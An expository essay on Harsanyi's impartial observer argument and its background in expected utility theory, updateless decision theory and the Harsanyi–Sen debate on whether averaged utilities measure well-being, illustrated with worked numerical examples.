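# Harsanyi's impartial observer argument and choosing a compromise before knowing one's own values

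## Utility, lotteries and choosing a policy in advance

In 1953 the economist John Harsanyi asked how a person would rank possible societies if he had to live in one without knowing which member he would be. He gave this imagined chooser an equal chance of being each member, with that member's income, health and tastes, and concluded that the chooser would prefer the society with the highest average utility. Later writers call the chooser the impartial observer and say he is behind a veil of ignorance. Most of them treat the veil as a thought experiment that may show what an unbiased moral judgment would look like.

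Since 2009, a small group of decision theorists has argued that a rational agent (a person, or anything else that makes choices) follows the policy it would have chosen before learning its situation, even when doing so now leaves it worse off. This idea could give the veil of ignorance more practical force. If these theorists are right, and if an agent's own values are among the things it could once have been ignorant of, then someone who knows exactly what she wants may still have a reason to compromise with people who want something else.

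Assessing that line of thought requires a numerical measure of how much someone wants something, and a way to evaluate rules for acting as well as single acts.

### Lotteries and utility numbers

A lottery, in the technical sense, is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, the probabilities adding up to one. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) pays 100 dollars with probability 0.5, 300 dollars with probability 0.3 and 200 dollars with probability 0.2. On average it pays 180 dollars. A person need not value it as she would value 180 dollars in her hand, though, since the first hundred may matter to her more than the third. Decision theorists therefore replace the dollars with utilities, numbers that represent how she values each outcome, and average those. The result is the lottery's expected utility:

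EU(L) = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the outcomes, p₁ to pₙ their probabilities, and u the person's utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. According to expected utility theory, a rational person prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, proposed deriving these numbers from a person's own preferences between lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the method with three holidays. Suppose you like Cardiff best, Amsterdam least, and Bangkok somewhere in between. Amsterdam gets the number 0 and Cardiff gets 1. You then compare a certain trip to Bangkok with a lottery that yields Cardiff with probability p and Amsterdam otherwise, and vary p until you are indifferent between them. If that happens at p = 3/4, Bangkok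 has utility 3/4, because the lottery's expected utility is 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1. If you were instead indifferent at p = 1/10, you would consider Bangkok hardly better than Amsterdam, since a small chance of Cardiff would make up the difference. Numbers constructed this way are von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities.

Nothing dictated the choice of 0 and 1 for the two ends. Put Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, and Bangkok has to go to 4, which is again three quarters of the way up. Each new number is four times the old one plus one. Two further lotteries show what the change does to your choices:

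| Option | Scale 0, 3/4, 1 | Scale 1, 4, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% Cardiff, 40% Amsterdam | 0.60 | 3.4 |
| Bangkok for certain | 0.75 | 4.0 |
| 80% Cardiff, 20% Amsterdam | 0.80 | 4.2 |

The order is the same in both columns because multiplying every utility by a positive constant a and adding a constant b never changes the ranking of lotteries. Since the probabilities sum to one, the expected utility of every lottery becomes a × EU + b, so the lotteries keep their order. (A negative a would reverse it.) A change that keeps the order of the outcomes but alters their spacing can change the ranking of lotteries. On the scale 0, 1/2, 1, Bangkok drops to 0.5, below the 60 percent lottery, and ranking by expected utility would favor a choice that you reject.

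So the zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, where one converts Celsius to Fahrenheit by multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32. The ratio between gaps is meaningful because it does not depend on these choices. The step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff on either utility scale.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern also proved that such numbers exist exactly when a person's preferences over lotteries meet four conditions. Completeness requires that she can compare any two lotteries. Transitivity requires that if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C. Continuity rules out outcomes so bad that she would not accept any chance of them, however tiny, for a modest gain. Independence requires that if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble between A and some third lottery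 to the same gamble with B in A's place.

Independence is the contested condition. In the early 1950s, the economist Maurice Allais devised a famous case against it. In one version, one of a hundred numbered tickets is drawn, and you choose between 2,400 dollars whichever it is and a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, 2,500 dollars on tickets 2 to 34 and 2,400 dollars on the rest. Many people take the sure 2,400. Now suppose tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option. Many of the same people switch to the gamble, though independence requires them to ignore the change because it affects both options equally. Some decision theorists conclude that these people are mistaken, others that the condition is too strict. Harsanyi needs the condition because his observer ranks societies by expected utility.

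The arbitrary zero and unit cause a different difficulty for averaging over people. Two travellers may both place Bangkok's utility 3/4 of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's, and agree about every lottery over the three cities. Yet one may love Cardiff while the other finds it only the least bad option. Their preferences over lotteries are the same either way, so without a further assumption we can't tell from their utilities whether it does more good to send the enthusiast to Cardiff and the other traveller to Bangkok or the reverse.

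### Judging an act before and after the news

An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns before it observes anything relevant to the decision. A policy is a rule that specifies in advance what to do for each possible observation, such as "take the bus if it rains, walk if it is dry."

In the example of buses and rain, it makes no difference whether you choose the whole policy the evening before or wait to see the weather, because how well the bus serves you in the rain does not depend on what you would have done on a dry day. The policy's prior expected utility therefore splits into a rainy part and a dry part, and the best choice for each part is also the best choice once you know the weather. The two methods can recommend different choices when the payoff in one situation depends on what the agent would have done in another.

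Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes such a situation. Omega, a being that can predict your decisions and never lies, tosses a fair coin. It comes up tails, and Omega asks you for 100 dollars. You get nothing in return. Omega also tells you that on heads it would have given you 10,000 dollars, but only if it had predicted that you would hand over the 100 on tails.

| Policy | On heads | On tails | Value before the toss | Value after seeing tails |
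|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | +10,000 | −100 | 4,950 | −100 |
| Refuse when asked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 4,950 dollars (half of 10,000 minus half of 100), and a policy of refusing has an expected value of zero. After a losing toss, the 10,000 dollars is out of reach and the only choice left is whether to lose 100. The table treats dollars as utilities. Someone who values each extra dollar less than the last would gain less from the policy of paying, but she would still prefer it if gaining 10,000 dollars would raise her utility by more than losing 100 would lower it.

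Nesov rules out the easy solutions. You learn of the arrangement only after the coin has landed, so you had no chance to sign a contract that would cost you 1,000 dollars for refusing. With such a contract, you would have paid without hesitation. The deal will never recur, so you have no reputation to protect. Nesov also stipulates that there is no parallel world of any significance in which the coin fell the other way and a copy of you collects the money.

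Omega, by contrast, doesn't have to be a perfect predictor for paying to be the better policy. Suppose it predicts payers and refusers with the same accuracy q. The policy of paying is then worth 5,000q − 50 dollars and the policy of refusing is worth 5,000(1 − q) dollars, so paying is better whenever q exceeds 0.505, which is only slightly better than chance.

Whether paying Omega is the better policy depends heavily on the prior. One reader of Nesov's post replied with a character called No-mega, who gives 10,000 dollars to those who would have refused Omega. Let p be the prior probability of meeting No-mega and 1 − p that of meeting Omega. Paying is worth 4,950(1 − p) and refusing is worth 10,000p, so paying is better only while p is below about one third. Two agents who both judge by their priors, and calculate correctly, can therefore give Omega different answers because their priors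 differ.

### Updateless choice

In ordinary decision theory, an agent who sees tails sets the probability of heads to zero and chooses the best action given tails. An updateless agent follows the policy that is best by its prior, even after an observation shows that following it will leave the agent worse off. It accepts that the coin fell tails and uses this to find out which part of the policy applies, but it still gives heads a probability of one half when working out which policy is best, so it pays.

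Wei Dai, a computer engineer, developed the idea into a theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), posted five months after Nesov's puzzle. Dai imagined an artificial agent with access to its own source code. The agent considers all the programs that might describe its world, works out how each would run if the agent's code gave one answer or another to the present input, and returns the answer with the best overall result. It never discards the programs that its observations contradict.

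Nesov's puzzle is Dai's first example, with heads as the losing side and a starting balance of 100 dollars. A payer ends with 0 or 10,100 dollars, 5,050 on average, and a refuser ends with 100 in both cases. The difference is still 4,950, since adding 100 to every outcome doesn't affect it. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*, Dai's post did not yet use the name "updateless decision theory", and Dai later added a note saying that the idea had come to be called that.

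Dai soon found a flaw in his first version, which the LessWrong wiki explains with another coin. Someone tosses it, shows you the result and lets you choose between $10 and $20. They also simulate what you would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and pay you nothing if the two choices differ. Of the four possible policies, always taking $20 earns $20, always taking $10 earns $10, and the two that vary with the coin earn nothing. An agent that optimises its answer to each observation separately may reason that it would have taken $10 had the coin landed the other way, and so take $10 now. An agent following the repaired theory chooses the whole policy at once and takes $20.

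The two standard theories of rational choice both recommend refusing to pay Omega. Causal decision theory evaluates an act by what it causes, and evidential decision theory by what one should expect on learning that one has performed it. Yet agents who follow either theory would bind themselves to pay if they had the chance early enough. A causal agent would do so only before Omega examines it, because after that its decision cannot influence the prediction. An evidential agent would do so at any time before it sees the coin, on the usual assumption that its choice and the prediction are correlated. Defenders of updateless choice regard this conflict between what an agent would commit to earlier and what it chooses later as a defect, and hold that an agent should act as it would have wanted to bind itself to act.

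Most academic decision theorists do not accept this. Functional decision theory, developed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is a close relative of Dai's theory. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill observed that many in the rationality community, the circle around LessWrong, take functional decision theory and its variants very seriously, while academic decision theorists do not. He objected that the theory can require an agent to take a loss it knows for certain it could avoid.

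Philosophers have long disagreed about how to handle plans that one will later want to abandon. The stock example is Ulysses, who wants to hear the sirens and sail home, but knows that once he hears them he will want to stay. A "sophisticated" chooser plans around what she will later want, so she has herself tied to the mast, which serves the same purpose as the contract in Nesov's story. A "resolute" chooser sticks to the plan that looked best at the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of the subject favours sophisticated choice because acting against one's present preferences to fulfil an old plan seems to defy the notion of preference.

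Updateless choice requires more than resoluteness. The resolute chooser made a plan, whereas Nesov's agent never did and pays because of a plan it would have made if asked in time. Harsanyi's observer is equally hypothetical, but his ignorance extends far beyond the result of a coin toss, since he does not know who he is or even what he will care about. Does that ignorance justify a compromise when the people who would have to honour it already know who they are? If it does, what weight should multiply each party's utility before the utilities are added?

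## Harsanyi's argument step by step

### Lerner, Vickrey and Harsanyi

Before Harsanyi, the economist Abba Lerner had also based a judgment about distribution on ignorance. In the mid-1940s he considered a planner who must divide a fixed sum of money among people who differ in how much they benefit from it. The planner knows which utility functions occur in the population, but not who has which. Lerner treated every way of matching functions to people as equally likely, and concluded that equal shares maximise expected social welfare. Stewart (2021), in *Uncertainty, Equality, Fraternity*, describes Lerner's idea as a forerunner of the veil of ignorance.

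A case with two people shows why. Suppose the planner has 100 dollars. One person gets utility √y from y dollars and the other gets 2√y, so each extra dollar adds less utility than the last for both, but the second person gets twice as much utility from any given amount. A planner who knew which was which would give the first person 20 dollars and the second 80, for a total utility of about 22.4. If she doesn't know but still splits the money this way, she has an even chance of giving the 80 dollars to the wrong person, which lowers the total to about 17.9. The gamble averages 20.1, while giving each person 50 dollars yields 21.2 for certain. Compared with equal shares, guessing right gains about 1.1 and guessing wrong loses about 3.3.

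Lerner's planner stands outside the group and already wants to maximise the sum of its members' utilities. Ignorance helps her decide how to divide the money, but it gives her no reason to add utilities up. Harsanyi wanted to derive the rule that utilities should be added.

William Vickrey came closer to this. *Measuring Marginal Utility by Reactions to Risk* (Vickrey 1945) is mainly about how to learn what an extra dollar is worth to people by watching them choose between gambles, but one paragraph concerns ethics. In it, Vickrey imagined someone deciding which of several economies to join, with "an equal chance of landing in the shoes of each member". In 1960 he restated the idea as the problem of a prospective immigrant who does not know what income he will have in each country.

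Vickrey's chooser does not know his income, but he keeps his own tastes. Suppose he compares an economy with three incomes of 100,000, 36,000 and 4,000 dollars to one where everyone has 40,000. If his utility rises in proportion to income, he prefers the unequal economy, which averages 46,667 dollars. If his utility is the square root of income (in thousands), the unequal economy is worth (10 + 6 + 2)/3 = 6 to him and the equal one about 6.3, so he prefers the equal one. Vickrey's argument therefore gives a single ranking only if everyone has the same attitude to gambles over income. Mongin's (2001) reconstruction of the argument in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics* adds the ethical objection that someone who judges every position by his own tastes is still judging from his own point of view, even if he doesn't know which position is his.

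In *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking*, Harsanyi (1953) considered what makes a value judgment about the distribution of income impartial. Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, explain the motivation with a poor man who recommends a distribution that heavily favours the poor. Nobody else can tell whether he has set his own interests aside. If he had to recommend a distribution without knowing his place in it, his interests could not influence him. Harsanyi therefore considered a judgment impartial if the person making it was completely ignorant of their own place, which he interpreted as having an equal chance of occupying each one.

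The 1953 paper did not make clear whether the chooser keeps his own tastes, as Vickrey's chooser does. Harsanyi settled this in a footnote to a longer 1955 paper, where the chooser has an equal chance of being put in each person's place, with that person's attitudes and tastes as well as income. He gave a full formal statement only in *Rational behavior and bargaining equilibrium in games and social situations* (1977), which treats ethics as a branch of a general theory of rational behaviour, alongside decision theory and game theory. Philosophers and economists usually mean the 1977 version when they discuss the impartial observer.

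### The premises

The argument concerns a society of n people. A social state describes how things stand for all of them, and may be as narrow as a list of incomes or as broad as a whole constitution. The observer has preferences over pairs (x, i), each of which means being person i, with i's tastes and character, in social state x.

An example that Mongin takes from Amartya Sen shows how much such a pair includes. A society has a devout Muslim and a devout Hindu among its members. In one state everybody eats pork, and in another everybody eats beef. The observer has to compare eating pork as the Muslim with eating beef as the Muslim, which is easy. He also has to compare eating pork as the Muslim with eating beef as the Hindu, so he must decide which of the two is worse off when each breaks a law he holds sacred. Preferences between being one person in one situation and being another person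 in another are called extended preferences.

The argument has four premises:

1. *Extended preference.* The observer can rank all lotteries over pairs of a person and a social state, including lotteries in which he might turn out to be any of several people.
2. *Expected utility.* His ranking meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.
3. *Acceptance.* When he compares lotteries in which he is certain to be person i, his ranking agrees with i's own.
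4. *Equal chance.* One social state is morally at least as good as another exactly when the observer likes the first at least as much as the second, given a chance of 1/n of being each person in it.

The observer can therefore face two sorts of chance. An identity lottery settles which person he will be, and an outcome lottery settles what happens to that person. The expected utility premise covers both lotteries and any mixture of them. *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics* (Harsanyi 1978) calls the rules of rational choice that imply this premise inescapable for policy decisions. Besides the ordinary laws of probability, Harsanyi needed only two of these rules. Under the first, lotteries are equally good if they give the same prizes with the same probabilities, whatever device produces the chances. The second, the sure-thing principle, is close to the independence condition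 that Allais's gamblers violate. John Rawls and others would give the observer a different rule for risk.

The principle of acceptance distinguishes Harsanyi's observer from Vickrey's. In the Muslim's place, the observer must prefer beef to pork, whatever he himself likes to eat. Harsanyi also called this principle consumer's sovereignty, the view that each person's own preferences should decide what counts as better for that person. It applies only when both options involve being the same person, so it does not help the observer choose between being the Muslim who eats pork and being the Hindu who eats beef.

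The equal chance premise assumes that an impartial judgment is one made in ignorance of who one is, and that this ignorance amounts to a probability of 1/n of being each person. Mongin points out that neither assumption follows by logic alone. One could accept that an impartial judge doesn't know who they are and still refuse to assign equal probabilities.

### From the premises to the average

Mongin calls the proof mathematically trivial but gives it in full to show what each premise is needed for. The proof goes as follows, with one strengthening explained below.

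1. Since the observer's ranking of lotteries meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, there is a function v that assigns a number to every pair (x, i) in such a way that he prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected v.

2. Pick one person, i, and look only at lotteries in which the observer is certain to be i. He ranks these by the expected value of v(x, i). By acceptance, person i ranks them in the same way. So the numbers v(x, i), taken over all the states x, are a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function for person i. Call it Uᵢ, so that Uᵢ(x) = v(x, i).

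3. By the equal chance premise, judging the state x means judging the identity lottery Lₓ, which gives the observer the pair (x, 1) with probability 1/n, the pair (x, 2) with probability 1/n, and so on up to (x, n).

4. The value of that lottery is its expected v, which is (1/n)·v(x, 1) + … + (1/n)·v(x, n). By step 2, each v(x, i) is Uᵢ(x). Writing V(x) for the result,

V(x) = (1/n) · [U₁(x) + U₂(x) + … + Uₙ(x)]

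5. The state x is therefore morally at least as good as the state y exactly when V(x) is at least as great as V(y).

The strengthening concerns step 2. Mongin's own version of acceptance requires the observer to agree with each person only about social states that are certain to occur. The numbers v(x, i) then rank the states as person i does, but their spacing need not be hers, because only her choices between lotteries can reveal it. Mongin and Pivato state the premise for lotteries, as above, so each person's willingness to gamble fixes the spacing of the numbers that the observer averages.

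Even so, step 2 leaves the zero and unit of person i's utility function open, and the observer chooses both when he places her life on his own scale. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, show how with a story about fruit. Ann likes bananas best and coconuts least, and on her own scale, where coconuts are 0 and bananas are 1, an apple has utility 1/2. The observer first asks where on his scale to put having a banana as Ann and having a coconut as Ann. Suppose he puts them at 0.9 and 0.3. Since he has to share Ann's attitude to lotteries, having an apple as Ann must then lie halfway between, at 0.6. In general,

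Uᵢ = aᵢ·uᵢ + bᵢ

where uᵢ is person i's utility on whatever scale she started with, aᵢ is the width the observer gives to one unit of that scale (0.6 for Ann), and bᵢ is where he puts its zero (0.3 for Ann).

The aᵢ affect which state ranks highest, but the bᵢ don't, because each bᵢ adds the same amount to V under every state. So Harsanyi's formula gives everyone equal weight only in the sense that the factor 1/n is the same for all once the observer has put everybody on one scale. Whether he has a sound basis for that scale depends on whether different people's utilities can be compared.

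### Three people, two arrangements

Suppose a society of three people must choose between arrangements A and B, and the observer has already put their utilities on a common scale.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrangement A | 10 | 4 | 1 | 15 | 5 |
| Arrangement B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| Fair coin: A on heads, B on tails | 7 | 4 | 2.5 | 13.5 | 4.5 |

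The observer has a one-third chance of being each person. Arrangement A is worth (10 + 4 + 1)/3 = 5 to him and arrangement B is worth 4, so he picks A. Compared with B, person 1 gains 6 from A, person 3 loses 3, and person 2 is indifferent.

Harsanyi's observer does not care about equality for its own sake. An observer who did might choose B, in which all three do equally well. Harsanyi's observer judges the possibility of being person 3 under A only by her number, which is 1, and somebody else having 10 does not make it worse. If person 3 herself minds the gap, her dislike has already lowered her number.

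The last row shows how the two sorts of chance combine. If a coin decides between the arrangements, the expected utilities are (10 + 4)/2 = 7 for person 1, 4 for person 2 and (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5 for person 3, which average 4.5. The observer also gets 4.5 if he averages over people first, which gives 5 for heads and 4 for tails, and then over the coin. The order makes no difference because he treats a one-third chance of *being* person 3 in the same way as a one-third chance of something happening *to* person 3. Someone who finds identity lotteries more or less frightening than ordinary gambles would reject that step.

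### One observer or many

The proof begins with a single observer and his function v. Harsanyi thought that any member of society could take the observer's part and would reach the same moral ranking. Mongin shows that the four premises don't guarantee this. They hold for each observer separately, and each may have a different v. If person k takes the part, he averages his own versions of everyone's utilities:

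Vₖ(x) = (1/n) · [Uₖ₁(x) + Uₖ₂(x) + … + Uₖₙ(x)]

Here Uₖ₁ is person 1's utility function on k's scale. Acceptance requires all observers to respect person 1's preferences, so their versions of her utility function can differ only in zero and unit. A difference in unit alone can make observers disagree. Suppose a second observer gives three times as much weight to what happens to person 3 as the first observer does. He assigns her 3 under A and 12 under B and keeps the other numbers the same. Both observers agree with person 3 about every lottery she could face, but the second observer's averages are 5.67 for A and 6.67 for B, so he picks B.

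To get one formula for everybody, Mongin adds a fifth premise, uniformity, under which all observers have the same extended preferences. He finds no good defence of it in Harsanyi's work. Harsanyi attributed differences in these preferences to our poor knowledge of psychology and expected them to disappear if we fully understood how people's circumstances shape their tastes. Mongin replies that people can understand each other perfectly and still differ about whom they would rather be. For example, a Londoner may prefer to live in Paris with a Parisian's taste for culture, while the Parisian prefers to live in London with a Londoner's taste for success.

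Without uniformity, the argument still yields what Mongin calls the "Many Impartial Observers" theorem. Each person who reasons as Harsanyi recommends ranks societies by a weighted average of everybody's utilities, with a positive weight for every person, but observers may disagree about the weights. Two people could therefore both reason from behind the veil and arrive at different terms for a compromise between parties.

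### The aggregation theorem

The 1955 paper contains a second argument for adding utilities up, now known as Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, and the two are easy to confuse because their formulas look alike. The theorem involves no observer and no ignorance of who one is. It concerns a moral ranking of prospects, that is, lotteries over social states, and has three assumptions. Each person's preferences obey expected utility theory. The moral ranking does so too. And the two are linked by a Pareto condition: if everybody is indifferent between two prospects, the prospects are morally equally good. It follows that the moral value of a prospect is a weighted sum of people's utilities:

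W = w₁·U₁ + w₂·U₂ + … + wₙ·Uₙ

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove this for two people, and their proof needs little more than a coin. Ann likes apples and Bob likes strawberries, though both like bananas even better, and both like coconuts least. Consider two prospects. In one, a fair coin decides whether they both get the fruit they like (an apple for her, a strawberry for him) or both get coconuts. In the other, the coin decides which of them gets the fruit they like while the other gets a coconut. Ann has an even chance of an apple and an even chance of a coconut in both prospects. Bob's chances are also the same in both. So each is indifferent, and by the Pareto condition the prospects are equally good. If we write W(apple, strawberry) for the moral value of Ann having an apple and Bob a strawberry, and set W(coconut, coconut) at zero, this means

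½·W(apple, strawberry) = ½·W(apple, coconut) + ½·W(coconut, strawberry)

and doubling both sides splits the value of the joint outcome into a part for Ann and a part for Bob. In Ann's part, Bob has a coconut throughout. Moral value therefore follows Ann's own preferences there (this uses a slightly stronger Pareto condition, by which a prospect that is better for someone and worse for nobody is better), and it equals her utility for the apple multiplied by some number w. That number is the moral value of giving Ann a banana while Bob has a coconut. Bob's part is his utility for the strawberry multiplied by a corresponding number.

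The proof depends on being able to combine any fruit for Ann with any fruit for Bob. Harsanyi used an assumption of this kind in 1955 without stating it. The philosopher Michael Resnik pointed it out in 1983, and Harsanyi made it explicit in 1992. The Pareto condition is more open to dispute. Someone who minds inequality could prefer the prospect in which Ann and Bob do well or badly together to the one in which one of them is bound to lose out, even though Ann and Bob are each indifferent between the two. The condition rules out that preference.

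The theorem does not fix the weights. Under the indifference condition alone, which Harsanyi assumed in 1955, some weights could be zero or negative. The stronger condition makes them all positive but does not restrict them further. For the three people above, A is better than B if person 3's weight is less than twice person 1's (6w₁ > 3w₃), but the theorem also allows moral rankings on which B is better. To get equal weights, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a separate principle of impartiality, on which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in which person has which level of well-being.

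The impartial observer needs no such addition, because his weights are probabilities. If he had a chance p₁ of being person 1, a chance p₂ of being person 2 and so on, the same derivation would give

V(x) = p₁·U₁(x) + p₂·U₂(x) + … + pₙ·Uₙ(x)

If the chances in the example were 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, A would be worth 3.4 and B would be worth 4, so the observer would pick B. He gives people equal weight because he has an equal chance of being each of them. Mongin thinks this affects how we should read the equal chance premise. If we defend it by saying that people deserve equal treatment, we have assumed equal weights from the start and can't claim to have derived them. If we defend it as the right way to represent ignorance, the argument establishes more, but it is open to the usual doubts about turning ignorance into equal probabilities.

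The Pareto condition is not one of the observer argument's premises either. It follows from ranking states by average utility, since a state in which everyone has a higher utility has a higher average. Acceptance instead links each person's preferences to the moral ranking, and Mongin and Pivato suggest that it is less demanding than the Pareto condition. But the observer argument requires extended preferences, such as a preference between being a Muslim who has eaten pork and being a Hindu who has eaten beef, and the aggregation theorem does not.

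### Average and total utility

Harsanyi's observer maximises average utility, whereas classical utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham wanted to maximise the total. While the number of people stays the same, both rules rank outcomes identically, because the average is the total divided by a fixed n. With three people, for example, if A has a total of 15 and B has 12, their averages are 5 and 4, so A ranks higher on either measure. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, a survey of the comparison problem, Harsanyi (2008) therefore treats the two rules as equivalent for most purposes but makes an exception for population policy.

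Total and average utility can rank societies differently when their populations differ in size. If person 3 had never been born and the other two people in arrangement A still had utilities of 10 and 4, the total would fall from 15 to 14, but the average would rise from 5 to 7. Someone who maximises the total therefore prefers the society with person 3, while someone who maximises the average prefers the one without her, even though her absence makes nobody better off.

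The choice of zero on the utility scale now affects the ranking by totals too. If we subtract 2 from every number, arrangement A becomes (8, 2, −1), with a total of 9, and the smaller society becomes (8, 2), with a total of 10, so the ranking reverses. Anyone who compares totals across populations of different sizes must therefore say which utility counts as zero, usually by asking at what point a life is neither better nor worse than no life at all. The smaller society still has the higher average after the subtraction, 5 compared with 3.

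The average has such problems too. Adding the same number to everybody's utilities doesn't change its rankings, but adding a number to one person's utilities can. If person 3's utilities rise by 10 under every arrangement, the averages of A and B rise by the same amount, so with the population fixed the observer still picks A. But A now averages (10 + 4 + 11)/3, or about 8.3, which beats the two-person society's 7. The observer only has to compare the sizes of different people's gains and losses as long as the same people exist in every state, but he has to compare how well off people are when the list of people changes.

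The observer favours averages because he is certain to be someone. He has a one-third chance of being each person under A and an even chance of being each person in the smaller society, so the absence of person 3 raises his chance of being each of the other two. If he could instead be any of the three *possible* people, he might never be born. If he gives never being born a utility of zero, the smaller society is worth (10 + 4 + 0)/3, or about 4.7, and A is worth 5, so he ranks them as total utility does. The same reasoning therefore leads to average or total utility depending on whether the people he might be include those who might not exist. The premises don't settle whether to include them, and acceptance does not obviously tell him what utility to give to never having existed.

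## What the averaged numbers measure

In the example with three people, the first observer ranked arrangement A above B, and the second, who gave three times as much weight to what happens to person 3, ranked B above A. Neither observer misread person 3's preferences, which would have been a mistake we could correct.

### Multiplying one person's utilities by three

On the second observer's scale, the example looks like this:

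| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrangement A | 10 | 4 | 3 | 17/3 ≈ 5.67 |
| Arrangement B | 4 | 4 | 12 | 20/3 ≈ 6.67 |

Person 3 would still make all the same choices, since multiplying her utilities by a positive constant doesn't change how she ranks lotteries. It changes only how her gains and losses compare with other people's. Moving from A to B now raises her utility by 9, which outweighs person 1's loss of 6.

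B wins whenever the factor is greater than 2, just as it would if person 3's utilities stayed the same and her weight were more than twice person 1's. So a dispute about the units of people's utilities is also a dispute about their weights.

Economists who evaluate policies have the same problem. In *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024) imagine two equally large groups choosing between a and b, where b gives everyone a utility of 0. In group 1, a gives 90 percent of people a utility of 1 and the rest −1. In group 2, it gives 30 percent a utility of 1 and the rest −1. The group averages are 0.8 and −0.4, which add up to 0.4, so a ranks higher. If we triple the utilities in group 2, its average falls to −1.2, the sum is −0.4, and b ranks higher. Each person chooses the same option either way, so we can't learn from data on choices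 which set of utilities is right. An analyst could require all utilities to lie between −1 and 1, but Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey think she could then no longer claim to maximise average utility in any meaningful sense.

They propose averaging people's choices instead of their utilities. In the example, society would choose a with probability 0.6, the average of 0.9 and 0.3. That is also how often a would win if someone drew a person at random and let that person decide. Tripling a group's utilities doesn't change the result because it doesn't change anyone's choice. But the rule also can't take account of whether a large loss to a few people outweighs small gains to many. Taking that into account requires comparing people's utilities.

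### Preferences over lotteries and well-being

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a separate objection that would apply even if everybody had the same utility function. Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility represents how a person ranks lotteries, but utilitarians want to add up well-being, meaning how well people's lives go for them. A person's utilities and well-being may rank outcomes in the same order but differ in the size of the gaps between them.

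Suppose that, on some independent measure of well-being, outcomes with utilities of 1, 4 and 10 have well-being levels of 1, 4 and 6 for all three people.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrangement A, utility | 10 | 4 | 1 | 15 |
| Arrangement A, well-being | 6 | 4 | 1 | 11 |
| Arrangement B, both measures | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

Harsanyi's observer still picks A, whereas someone who adds up well-being picks B. The two measures differ because these people like to gamble with their well-being. Each would rather toss a coin for the best or worst outcome than have the middle one for certain, since the coin toss has an expected utility of 5.5 and the middle outcome has 4. But the coin toss yields an average well-being of 3.5, compared with 4 for the middle outcome.

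Cautious people's utility, by contrast, rises more and more slowly as their well-being increases, so a sum of their utilities gives extra weight to the gains of people who are badly off. Prioritarians, who think benefits matter more when they go to the worse off, favour such a formula, and utilitarians reject it. So even if Harsanyi is right that the observer maximises average utility, the observer may not be a utilitarian.

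Sen therefore distinguished what he called V-values, the numbers that predict choices under risk, from measures of welfare. He granted that the V-values of social welfare are a weighted sum of individual V-values, but saw no obligation to use V-values whenever one talks about welfare. Weymark's *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (1991) formalized the objection. Harsanyi's premises determine how the observer ranks arrangements, but many formulas produce the same ranking. If we replace each person's utility with its square root, then square the new numbers before adding them, the observer's ranking stays the same. If the square roots measured well-being, the observer would be adding up squares of well-being. The economist John Roemer stated the conclusion in the title of a 2010 chapter, *Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Is Not a Utilitarian*.

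### Harsanyi's answer

Harsanyi replied in 1977 that if individuals and society both obey the rules of rational choice, Sen will always have to choose the policy that maximises a weighted sum of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities. Sen would then be acting as a utilitarian while refusing to call these utilities measures of welfare, which Harsanyi called a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation."

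This doesn't show that utility measures well-being. But Harsanyi's premises imply that A is better in the last example, so anyone who prefers B because of its higher total well-being must reject one of them. The obvious one to reject is acceptance, which requires an observer who is certain to be person 1 to rank lotteries as person 1 does. Person 1 would take the coin toss, but an observer who maximises expected well-being would refuse it on his behalf.

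In *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories*, Hosoya (2023) reaches a similar conclusion about Harsanyi's aggregation theorem. He supposes that people have a second measure of how strong one improvement is compared with another, and that the moral ranking adds up both measures, each with its own weights. He proves that the two measures must then agree for every person, provided that at least two people are not indifferent to everything and any situation for one person can be combined with any situation for another.

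In a simplified version of Hosoya's example, person 1's utility is the square root of his money, but the strength of an improvement for him is the number of dollars he gains. Person 2 can receive a benefit worth 1 unit of utility. If the moral ranking adds up utilities, this benefit exactly compensates for a fall in person 1's money from 1 dollar to 0, from 4 to 1, or from 9 to 4, since each fall costs him 1 unit. Measured by strength, the falls are 1, 3 and 5 dollars, and a fixed benefit to person 2 can't be exactly as strong as all three. So the ranking cannot also add up strengths of improvement. Hosoya attributes the conflict to Harsanyi's indifference condition, which requires society to take the same attitude to risk as the person affected when a lottery affects only one person. He thinks society should be free to be more careful.

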